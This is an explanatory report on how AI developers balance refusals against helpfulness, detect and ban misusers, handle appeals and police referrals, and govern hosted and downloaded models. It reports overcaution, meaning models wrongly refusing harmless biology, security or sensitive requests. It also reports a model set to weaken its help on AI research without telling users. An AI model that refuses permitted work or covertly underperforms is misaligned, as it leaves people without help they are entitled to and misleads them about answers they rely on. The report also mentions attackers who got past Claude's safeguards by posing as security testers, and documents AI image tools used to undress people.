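If the harm from helping someone who misuses the model is 999 times the loss from refusing an innocent user, the company should refuse whenever the probability of misuse is above 0.1%, even though nearly everyone it refuses will be innocent.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Dangerous and useful work can look very similar in biology. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic judged that delaying the whole model until it had a more precise classifier would hurt users more than the broad block.

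In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the system then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. Users can now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and school biology, but the safeguards still divert questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Much of the original blocking was evidently avoidable with a few weeks of work on the classifier. The remaining cases are harder because the same knowledge has both harmless and harmful uses.

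Refusal training and system prompts involve the same trade-off. For its September system card, Anthropic tested several models on clearly harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. It tested each model with and without the system prompt of its consumer app.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: alone | With the app's prompt | Harmless requests refused: alone | With the app's prompt |
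|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The prompt made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. If 100 of 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects were harmful, the prompt would prevent about five harmful answers from Fable 5.1 and cause about 34 wrongful refusals, or roughly seven for each harmful answer prevented. That is probably worthwhile if the harmful answers concern violence against children, but not if they concern mild rudeness.

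What counts as a harmful answer is also debatable. Much of Fable 5.1's lower score came from questions about illegal drugs. In one test it declined to name a dose for an injection but described how to inject more safely. Under Anthropic's deliberately strict grading, many such answers count as failures, but a health worker trying to prevent overdoses and infections might consider some of them correct.

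Anthropic ran these tests without the safety classifiers included in the finished product, so a biologist will get far more refusals than the table shows. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside testers recorded many refusals after Fable 5's launch. The model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI, and about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

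Refusal rates also depend on the developer and on the difficulty of the test. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested how models that process audio respond to harmless spoken requests that sound harmful. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 48.8% of them, and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. These rates are more than a hundred times as high as Fable 5.1's in the app, but the difference doesn't measure the models' quality, because the researchers chose requests that were likely to cause mistakes.

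Developers still face a trade-off between helping with legitimate work and refusing misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests in which models worked as agents on a computer. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

### Who loses when a filter is too strict

Wrongful refusals mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks "How to kill a python process". The question is about stopping a computer program, but a model may have learned to associate its words with violence. When developers train a model to reject a larger share of harmful requests, it tends to reject more harmless ones like this too.

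The same mechanism can harm people with more at stake. A woman who wants help with a police statement about her abuse has to describe it, often in words an abuser would use. A sex educator has to name body parts and acts, and an illustrator may need a nude figure. Lawyers and judges in criminal cases routinely work with descriptions of crimes. Explaining this honestly can make matters worse for them, given the finding that models may refuse more when a prompt mentions legal authority.

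A refusal does less damage if the user knows about it. Researchers who are openly refused can use another tool, but they may build on a deliberately weak answer if they don't know it is weak. Anthropic stated in Fable 5's system card at launch that the model would limit its help with some research on advanced language models without telling the user. Willison (2026) recounts the protests that followed and Anthropic's admission to Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". The company agreed to make the limits visible.

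Refusals can also drive customers away. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. This gives developers a reason to correct wrongful refusals that annoy paying customers, but not to protect the colleague in the photograph, who is not a customer.

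Anthropic's partial solution is to check who the user is. Everyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This suits a laboratory with an address and a public record, but does little for an abuse survivor, who may have good reasons not to identify herself. It also would not help with the photograph, because a verified user can still lack the colleague's consent.

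### Whether models know what other societies accept

Outside the clearest cases, a refusal policy relies on the model's estimate of what people find acceptable. Editing a photo to show someone in swimwear might be a mild joke among friends in one society and ruin a woman's reputation in another. There is good evidence on everyday norms in the United States, and language models estimate those norms more accurately than most individuals do. They are much worse at estimating how norms differ between societies.

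Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared predictions from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated 150 scenarios, which combined 15 behaviours, such as laughing or kissing, with ten situations. The researchers named a society and asked each model to predict that society's average rating for each scenario.

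All four models made societies look too similar. For each scenario, the researchers divided the spread of a model's estimates across societies by the spread of the real ratings. A result of 1 would mean the model had the size of the differences right, but the averages were between 0.43 and 0.49. The models also often misjudged which societies were stricter. Across societies, the correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. None reproduced the difference the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the researchers used Arabic.

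Prompting in local languages improved the estimates a little, but every model still understated the differences. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were close to their estimates for the United States and other English-speaking countries. The estimates for the United States did not match actual American opinion especially well, so a model's default answers may reflect a stereotype of American norms.

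An older comparison, *EvalMORAAL* (2025), looks much more favourable. It asked models to reason about whether people in a given country would accept a given behaviour, and the best models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, reached correlations of at least 0.85 with survey answers on moral topics. The results may be compatible, because a model can score well across many topics by knowing that people nearly everywhere condemn some acts more than others, and still be poor at ranking countries on any one topic. A refusal policy that has to work in many countries depends on getting that ranking right.

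The models did better on behaviour that people object to as vulgar, especially kissing and flirting, and worse on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. This is mildly encouraging for sexual imagery, which Eriksson and colleagues did not test, but less so for norms about disclosing AI help, which are new and seldom concern vulgarity. The study measured what models predict about people, not what they refuse to do, and its respondents were mostly students. Still, the models made errors even when told which society to describe, so a deployer that wants its product to respect local norms can't rely on naming the country in the system prompt and will have to write out the rules the model should follow.

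## How do developers find and remove users who break the rules?

Refusals stop only requests that a model or its filters flag as misuse at the time. A scammer can ask for a polite email, then a translation, then a list of names, and each request looks harmless on its own. Developers therefore also watch how people use their services over time and remove the accounts of those who break the rules.

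### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company finds and removes ChatGPT users who break the rules. Automated systems examine what users write and their account activity. These systems include safety classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known prohibited files. A match is strong evidence that a file is on the list, but hash matching cannot recognise new prohibited files. Classifiers can, but they make more mistakes.

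Some misuse shows up only across many accounts. If a thousand accounts each ask for one enthusiastic product review, no single conversation breaks a rule. Staff could find the pattern by reading every conversation, but few users would accept that. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that lets analysts look for such patterns without reading most conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group for analysts. Anthropic reported using Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Clio protects privacy only partly, because a machine still processes the conversations and someone has to look at individual accounts before banning them.

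When OpenAI's systems flag an account, trained staff with limited access to user data review the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's earlier behaviour. They may dismiss the flag, find a violation or refer the case for deeper investigation. This step needs people because a thriller writer and someone planning a murder can use much the same words.

The mildest penalty is a warning, which suits a user who misunderstood the rule. Anthropic may also suspend or close an account, and some developers limit how many requests a user can make. When OpenAI bans someone, it aims to close their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones.

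A banned user can still go to a competitor, so companies share some of what they learn. OpenAI passes information to partners "where appropriate". Sharing works best for known abuse images, because the same file produces the same fingerprint at every company. Scammers can reword their requests for each service, so those requests have no matching fingerprint. Sharing names or account details would catch more people, but one company's mistake could then lock an innocent person out of several services.

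US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews the reports and sends them to the police. When a user seems likely to commit violence, the company mostly has to decide for itself whether to tell anyone.

### Why most flags for rare misuse are wrong

Suppose a service has 100 million users and 1,000 of them misuse it. Even a detector that catches 99% of the misusers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would produce about 100,000 false flags and 990 correct ones, so only about 1% of the flagged users would have done anything wrong.

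In general, if *b* is the share of users who are misusers (the base rate), *s* the share of misusers that the detector catches and *f* the share of innocent users it flags, then

share of flags that are correct = *b* × *s* ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

When *b* is tiny, innocent users so outnumber misusers that even a very small *f* produces more false flags than correct ones. A second check greatly raises the share of flags that are correct. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, 891 misusers and about 1,000 innocent users remain flagged, so about 47% of the flags are correct.

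| After | Misusers still flagged | Innocent users still flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector | 990 | about 100,000 | 1% |
| A second check | 891 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| A third check as good as the second | 802 | about 10 | 99% |

Each check also misses some misusers, and by the end 198 of the original 1,000 have escaped. At ten minutes a case, reviewing the first batch of flags would take about nine people a full year.

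The calculation also assumes that the second check doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the detector. Suppose the detector mistakes crime fiction for real plans, and the reviewer sees the same few lines and is fooled half the time. About 50,000 innocent users would still be under suspicion, and fewer than 2% of the remaining flags would be correct. A reviewer who can see that the user has been writing a novel for six months is far more useful than a second classifier trained on the same examples as the detector.

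Automated bans are much less likely to hit innocent users when the misuse is common. If one user in a hundred runs a spam account, about 91% of the accounts the same detector flags will be spam, even without a second check. A company can reasonably automate bans for bulk spam and still need people to review suspected threats of violence, which are rarer.

### What the published figures count

Anthropic publishes the most useful enforcement figures of the three largest American developers. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, about eight times as many as the company reported for the previous half-year. The earlier figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and from the campaign site No AI Lockout, which reproduces the company's appeal figures for late 2025.

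| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | about 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The eightfold jump in 2026 may reflect more users, better detection or a wave of automatically created accounts. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, so the jump doesn't show how much misuse grew. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban, alongside repeated breaches of the usage policy, so some of the 11.4 million may have done nothing that most people would call misuse. One person can also hold many accounts, so the number of people banned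 may be lower.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page does not count bans, appeals or referrals to the police, but it does count child-safety reports. OpenAI sent 126,597 of these to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, compared with Anthropic's 15,079. OpenAI had sent 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and only 947 in the first half of 2024, according to a summary of Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. These figures don't measure the number of offenders, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or file, and the totals include follow-up reports. They also don't show that ChatGPT attracts more abusers than Claude, because OpenAI has far more users and a company that looks harder will find more abuse.

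Hash matching, which detects files already on a list, produced 12,614 of Anthropic's reports, or about five in six. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for abuse images that nobody has catalogued. This split probably reflects what is easy to detect more than what users do.

Google also publishes its reports to NCMEC, but Ars Technica notes that it doesn't specify how many relate to AI. Klyman noted that in 2024 Google disclosed taking no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Google has since reported disabling accounts connected with attackers, but it gives no total (Google, 2026).

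The companies' threat reports add cases to these counts:

- OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. Its members wrote some ChatGPT prompts by hand and left other conversations with victims to an automated chatbot.
- OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. They also had ChatGPT write code to automate logins and edit their internal work reports.
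- Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them.
- Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. In 2026 Google identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which takes advantage of a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, that it believes the attacker developed with AI.

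Such cases show that monitoring can uncover serious operations, but companies can report only the operations they catch, and they choose which of those to publish. People who paste their work reports into ChatGPT are unusually easy to catch, and more careful operators may never appear in a threat report.

The most important missing number is the amount of misuse that goes undetected, since a rise in bans could mean better enforcement or more misuse. A company could estimate it by comparing two separate ways of finding misusers. Suppose its classifiers identify 1,000 fraudulent accounts in a month, while banks and victims report 100, including 40 that the classifiers also found. The classifiers then seem to catch about 40% of fraud, which implies roughly 2,500 fraudulent accounts in all. The true figure would be higher if some frauds are hard for both the classifiers and the victims to notice.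 None of the published counts includes such an estimate, although Google has some of the information needed for one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini and on investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Mandiant investigates break-ins for the organisations that suffer them, so it can learn of an attack even if nothing in Gemini looked suspicious.

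### Wrongful bans and weak appeals

Anthropic reversed 42,000 of its 11.4 million bans, so at least some were mistakes. The total number of wrongful bans is probably between 42,000 and 1.2 million, which is a very wide range for a company to leave the public with. The lower figure leaves out innocent people who gave up and appeals that failed but should have succeeded. The upper figure assumes that the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, which is almost certainly false because someone running 500 spam accounts has little reason to appeal.

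The best recent reporting on wrongful bans concerns Meta's social networks, where people lose accounts over their posts rather than their use of an AI model, but the problem is much the same. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of July 2026. In March, Meta announced that AI would judge more breaches of its rules and handle more appeals. Months later, it laid off thousands of staff, including people who did that work.

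Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta accused them of fraud, rejected their appeal after a week and told them, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken control of them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only after a newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations and human review.

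Meta's spokesman answered that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. The comparison is a fair defence against the charge that AI moderators are worse than people, but it doesn't show how often either is wrong. A system with a 13% lower error rate can still ban more innocent people if Meta uses it on more accounts.

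It also doesn't answer the complaint about appeals. An appeal's value depends on its independence from the first review, because a similar system reading the same evidence will tend to repeat the same mistakes. Rodney needed someone to consider that she had not written her posts, which the posts themselves did not show. Anthropic's appeal form could also fail a person in her position, because banned users have to log in to reach it, and the victim of a hijacked account may be unable to do so.

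Many developers disclose little about appeals. Klyman cites a 2024 review of 14 developers, in which eight disclosed whether users could appeal and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason for enforcement decisions. Klyman also expects AI companies to repeat a pattern critics have found on social media, where enforcement falls disproportionately on Muslims, people of colour and dissidents, who often have fewer ways to make a company reconsider. Most people also lack the support of a national newspaper, which Rodney eventually had.

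### Researchers who test for misuse

Safety researchers have to ask a model to help with crimes to find out whether it will, so their accounts look like criminals' accounts. Companies can't just rely on users' own explanations to tell the two apart. The hackers in Anthropic's espionage case, for example, told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences.

Klyman reports that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from their acceptable use policies. A ban can end a study halfway through, and a researcher who fears one may avoid testing the most dangerous behaviour or publishing the result. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies to stop enforcing their policies disproportionately against such work.

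In 2024, a group that included Klyman proposed a safe harbour for researchers who act in good faith and disclose what they find responsibly. Developers would make a legal commitment not to sue these researchers and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts for their research, with an independent body, such as a university, deciding who qualifies for the technical protection. The technical commitment matters more in daily work, because a company can close an account in seconds and seldom sues anyone. It is also harder to keep, because automated enforcement has to exempt the right accounts.

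Companies have been more willing to give researchers permission case by case than to accept a general rule. Anthropic, for example, rewards people for breaking its safeguards and vets organisations that want access to Mythos. Such programmes produce useful findings and keep criminals from posing as researchers. But the company chooses who takes part and usually what they may test. An uninvited academic who tests whether a chatbot will help a stalker still risks losing their account. An outside body would solve most of this problem at little risk to the companies if it vetted researchers and kept a record of what they did.

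### When should a company call the police?

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, the German broadcaster DW reports. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

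OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers considered banning it and referring the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the police released her name, the company discovered that she had been using a second account.

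British Columbia makes a harsher allegation in a lawsuit it filed in California in September, which Weichel (2026) describes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders overruled them. No court has tested the allegation, and CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) confirms only that staff considered a referral. OpenAI has refused to give the province the conversations, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was.

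OpenAI has since allowed its reviewers to refer a case even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a time, and mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under these criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the threshold for automated flags. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the failure to alert the police, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

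OpenAI has asked a US court to dismiss dozens of claims by victims and families, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. It is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The provincial attorney general has asked Ottawa to amend the criminal law to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)).

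Canada's federal bill C-34, in the text published by Parliament, would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The bill would not require the company to call the police, but the company would have to disclose what criteria it uses, "if any", for notifying them, and how often it does so. OpenAI's transparency page does not include that number.

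After the Tumbler Ridge attack, it is easy to argue that companies should report threats to the police. The company may be the only one that knows about a threat, and a ban won't stop a person who no longer needs the chatbot. In its lawsuit, British Columbia argues that one telephone call could have prevented the attack. That is possible, but it depends on what the police would have done with a warning nearly eight months beforehand.

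Privacy advocates have serious objections, and the anger began before the shooting. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the reaction when OpenAI disclosed that it scanned conversations and referred some of them to the police. People tell chatbots things they would tell no one else, and they may stop if they think the police are listening. OpenAI partly accepted this argument. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes the company as saying it did not refer users who might harm themselves, out of respect for their privacy. The Canadian site Seek Your Sounds reports that OpenAI also worried that a police visit can itself be distressing.

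Legal penalties could make companies report too much. An Epoch Times opinion article on Bill C-34 cites fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue and argues that unclear duties will make companies more cautious. The government's review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill affects. Reporting is also more dangerous in some countries than in others, and a company that applied one rule everywhere could give a dissident's angry messages to the government the dissident fears.

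In the base-rate example, if a company referred everyone who remained after the second check, the police would investigate about 1,000 innocent people to reach 891 misusers, and few of the misusers would ever have hurt anyone. But a referral can also serve as the independent third check, because the police may know things the company can't see, such as that a person owns guns or has threatened a classmate. They can often look into such things without sending armed officers to the door.

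This supports a lower threshold for reporting users to the police than the one OpenAI applied in 2025. Requiring a threat to be imminent makes little sense when a company sees only part of a person's life, and in this case the attack came almost eight months after the ban. A company should report when trained reviewers who have read the whole history find a credible threat to someone's life, even if the threat has no date. It should send only what the police need to assess the threat and publish how many referrals it makes. It should also learn from the police how many referrals proved justified, because otherwise nobody will know whether the threshold is too high or too low.

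### How banned users come back

A ban is weak when a service doesn't know who its users are. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account after OpenAI banned her first. OpenAI already had a system for detecting people who return after a ban for violent content, but it missed her. Such systems typically compare email addresses, phone numbers, payment cards, devices and network addresses. A person who changes all of these looks like a new customer, and a free account doesn't require a payment card.

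An identity document is harder to replace. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide a government ID before using some of its advanced models through its API, and it let each ID verify only one organisation every 90 days. To return, a banned customer needs another person's ID. A criminal group can buy or borrow one, but the requirement would stop many individuals.

Identity checks on everyone would make bans much more effective, but they would also link hundreds of millions of people's private conversations to their real names. A data breach or a government demand could expose all of them. In the base-rate example, a universal check would collect documents from about 100,000 innocent people for every misuser. It seems more sensible to ask for identification only when someone wants an especially dangerous ability, or when an account closely resembles one that the company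 has banned.

Age checks serve a different purpose, deciding what protections a user should get. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating from people's behaviour whether they are under 18, and adults it misjudges can prove their age with a selfie or an ID. If such a system misjudged 1% of 500 million adults, five million would have to send in a picture or accept a teenager's version of the product. OpenAI's parental controls avoid the guesswork by linking a teenager's account to a parent's. Parents can't read the conversations, but the company may notify them if its reviewers see signs of acute distress. A teenager can avoid these controls by opening another account with a false age.

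Governments are pushing companies towards stricter checks. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the main measure in Bill C-34 is a temporary ban on social media accounts for people under 16, which would require some operators to verify age. These checks only need to show that someone is old enough, so a service could accept proof of age from a third party without learning the person's name. The check would then not help the service recognise that person if they returned after being removed for breaking the rules.

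## Do the rules still hold when others host or download the model?

A developer can read conversations and close accounts only on a service it runs. Many people use its models through another company's product, and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on their own computer. The developer's written rules usually still apply to these people, but it may be unable to detect or respond to a breach.

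### From the developer to the end user

Suppose a developer forbids using its model for romance scams. A cloud company hosts the model, a software business uses it to build a writing assistant, and one of the business's customers uses the assistant to write love letters to people he intends to defraud. He has agreed to the software business's terms, the business has agreed to the cloud company's, and the cloud company has a contract with the developer. The developer can require each company to pass the developer's rules on to the next, but it has no dealings with the scammer and probably doesn't know he exists.

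| How the user reaches the model | Who can see the conversation | Whose terms the user accepts | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | The developer | The developer's | The developer |
| A product that gets the model directly from the developer | The business; the developer, if it keeps the data | The business's | The business; the developer, usually by cutting off the whole business |
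| A product that gets the model from a cloud host | The business; the host, if its terms allow | The business's | The business; the host, usually by cutting off the whole business |
| A download on the user's own computer | The user | The model's licence, if it has one | Nobody |

A developer that sells access directly to the software business, through a programming interface (API), does receive the scammer's requests, but they arrive under the business's account with all its other customers' requests. If five of the assistant's 10,000 customers are scammers, closing that account stops all five but also cuts off the other 9,995. The developer will usually prefer to ask the business to find the five, which takes staff time and loses the business paying customers. Since 2025, OpenAI has let businesses attach a coded identifier to each customer's requests, so that it can block one customer without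 learning their name. This works only if the business assigns the identifiers carefully and notices when a blocked customer signs up again.

According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, developers in early 2024 ran extra abuse filters in their own chatbots that users could not switch off, but set almost no safety requirements for businesses that used the API (*Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*). Filters on a model's output also miss misconduct by the business itself, such as failing to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. OpenAI later introduced ID checks on organisations, which can identify the software business but not a scammer who uses its software.

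### When the developer agrees not to look

Many businesses want the developer to see as little of their data as possible. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records has good reason, and often a legal duty, to keep them from outsiders. In 2025 OpenAI's usual terms let it keep API requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosts models from many developers, ran them in accounts the developers could not access, so Anthropic did not see what Bedrock's customers asked Claude.

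If a developer agrees not to store a customer's data, a safety classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer loses most of its other methods. It can't compare today's request with last week's, so it can't notice that a polite email, a translation and a list of names belong to the same fraud. When the classifier flags a request, no reviewer can read the rest of the conversation, and a customer who appeals has no record to point to. If the developer keeps the classifier's results but deletes the text, nobody can tell which flags are right, and most flags for rare misuse are wrong.

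The software business is then the only company able to investigate the scammer. It may have three employees, none of whom know how to recognize a romance scam.

### Hosts that carry many developers' models

Klyman wrote in 2024 that companies hosting other developers' models had their own acceptable use policies, which did not match the developers' policies. A host could enforce each developer's policy separately, but it would then need different filters for different models, and a filter for the glorification of violence needs different data from a filter for malware. If it instead wrote one policy to satisfy every developer, it would have to apply the strictest rule on each subject to all its models. Customers would then be unable to use Meta's model for campaign leaflets, which Meta allowed, because another developer had banned them. Software for filtering requests and responses was available,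 but Klyman found little evidence that hosts used it to enforce developers' rules.

The inconsistency also affects users, who may be subject to three policies in one day if they talk to a phone assistant, read a search engine's summaries and use a chatbot. Klyman expects this to cause accidental misuse, because few people will learn how the policies differ.

Klyman argues that these policies also shift responsibility and legal liability from companies to users. In its licence for the Llama models, Meta requires users to "indemnify and hold harmless Meta" against claims arising from their use of the models. A corporation with lawyers will take such a clause seriously, but Klyman doubts that the policies do much to change how the average individual behaves. Holding users responsible makes sense when someone generates self-harm content to spread online, but not when a person at risk of self-harm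 turns to a chatbot for help.

Some later evidence suggests that a developer's rule can change what a host offers. Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, prohibited sexually explicit uses from 31 July 2025. Civitai, a site where people share and run image models, announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it was withdrawing Stability AI's core models from its own image generator to comply. Civitai ran that generator itself, so it would have been responsible for any breach, but it could do nothing about copies that people had already downloaded.

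Hosts can also apply such terms selectively. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that a co-founder of Hugging Face, one of the largest libraries of downloadable models, removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's voice, partly because the terms of some underlying software forbade political uses. Models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice stayed up.

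AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, complicate this further because one agent may use several developers' models. Klyman pointed out that it was unclear how to combine two acceptable use policies in such a system, and there is still little public evidence of how agent makers handle it. Using several models also makes monitoring harder. The Chinese state-sponsored hackers whom Anthropic caught did much of their work with Claude. If they had divided it among several developers' models, each developer would have seen only part of it.

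### Image tools on Hugging Face

The most detailed recent evidence about a host comes from *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study of Hugging Face for the watchdog AI Forensics. Hugging Face has about 1.5 million Spaces, which are tools that outsiders write and anyone can run in a browser. In June 2026, the researchers collected the most popular Spaces for 14 generative tasks and used a language model to read the source code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the output for prohibited content, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture.

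A review of the code would miss a refusal built into the model, so the researchers also tested the models behind the top image-editing Spaces. When asked in plain words, seven of the nine undressed an AI-generated person in a picture.

The researchers then put up image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% asked the tool to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, who was nearly always a woman. Roughly 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) concerned a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests showed recognisable people. Most of the others seemed to show ordinary people, although the researchers could not tell how many of them were real.

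Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. The figure may well be too low for tools that do advertise such use, but it could be too high for other ordinary image editors, because people whom mainstream apps refuse have to look elsewhere, while someone who wants to remove a background can use any of those apps. Users who got an error may also have reworded the request and tried again, so the same request would be counted twice.

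Senator Maggie Hassan's letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, cites a WIRED report on Hugging Face's response. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some makers of image-editing tools had adopted, and reportedly said that it could not technically filter requests or scan outputs across the platform. Hassan asked the company to explain what it, the operator of a Space, the model's developer and any other provider were each supposed to do to prevent misuse. In France, the high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

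The technical objection is partly right, because each Space is a program written by its author, and requests probably don't pass through any one point in a standard form. But Hugging Face can do much better without filtering everything. A small research group tested the models behind the most prominent Spaces by hand, and the company could do the same for the few hundred most popular tools. It could also require Spaces that edit photographs to check their output for nudity, as a few authors already do with a free checker made for Stable Diffusion. This check can't determine whether the person pictured consented, but a general photo editor has little need to produce nudes.

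### Licences for models that anyone can download

Developers can't stop someone from using a downloaded model by closing an account, but they can attach conditions to the model's licence. A responsible AI licence lets people use, change and share a model as long as they avoid a list of prohibited uses, and anyone who passes the model on must attach the same restrictions. The international research groups BigScience and BigCode released their language models under such licences. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, and by 2024 more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face carried the Llama 2 version.

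Klyman found that developers that release their weights ban more uses on average than those that don't, with 24.5 prohibited uses per policy compared with 20. This may be because a developer loses little by adding a ban it can't enforce. Broad wording can also put honest users in breach. Meta banned uses of Llama 2 related to operating "heavy machinery" without defining the term, so a company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands might have violated the policy.

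These are copyright licences, but it is unclear whether anyone holds a copyright in a model's weights, the billions of numbers that a computer calculates during training. Copyright normally protects what people create, and the developer's staff made creative choices about the data and the design but did not choose the numbers. If a court decided that weights have no copyright, people would not need the developer's permission to copy them, and the developer would have to rely mainly on contract law.

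A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose Ana downloads a model, accepts the licence and gives a copy to Ben, who uses it to make fake nudes. The developer could perhaps sue Ana for sharing the model without the restrictions. But Ben accepted no terms, so the developer has little to sue him for unless it holds a copyright in the model.

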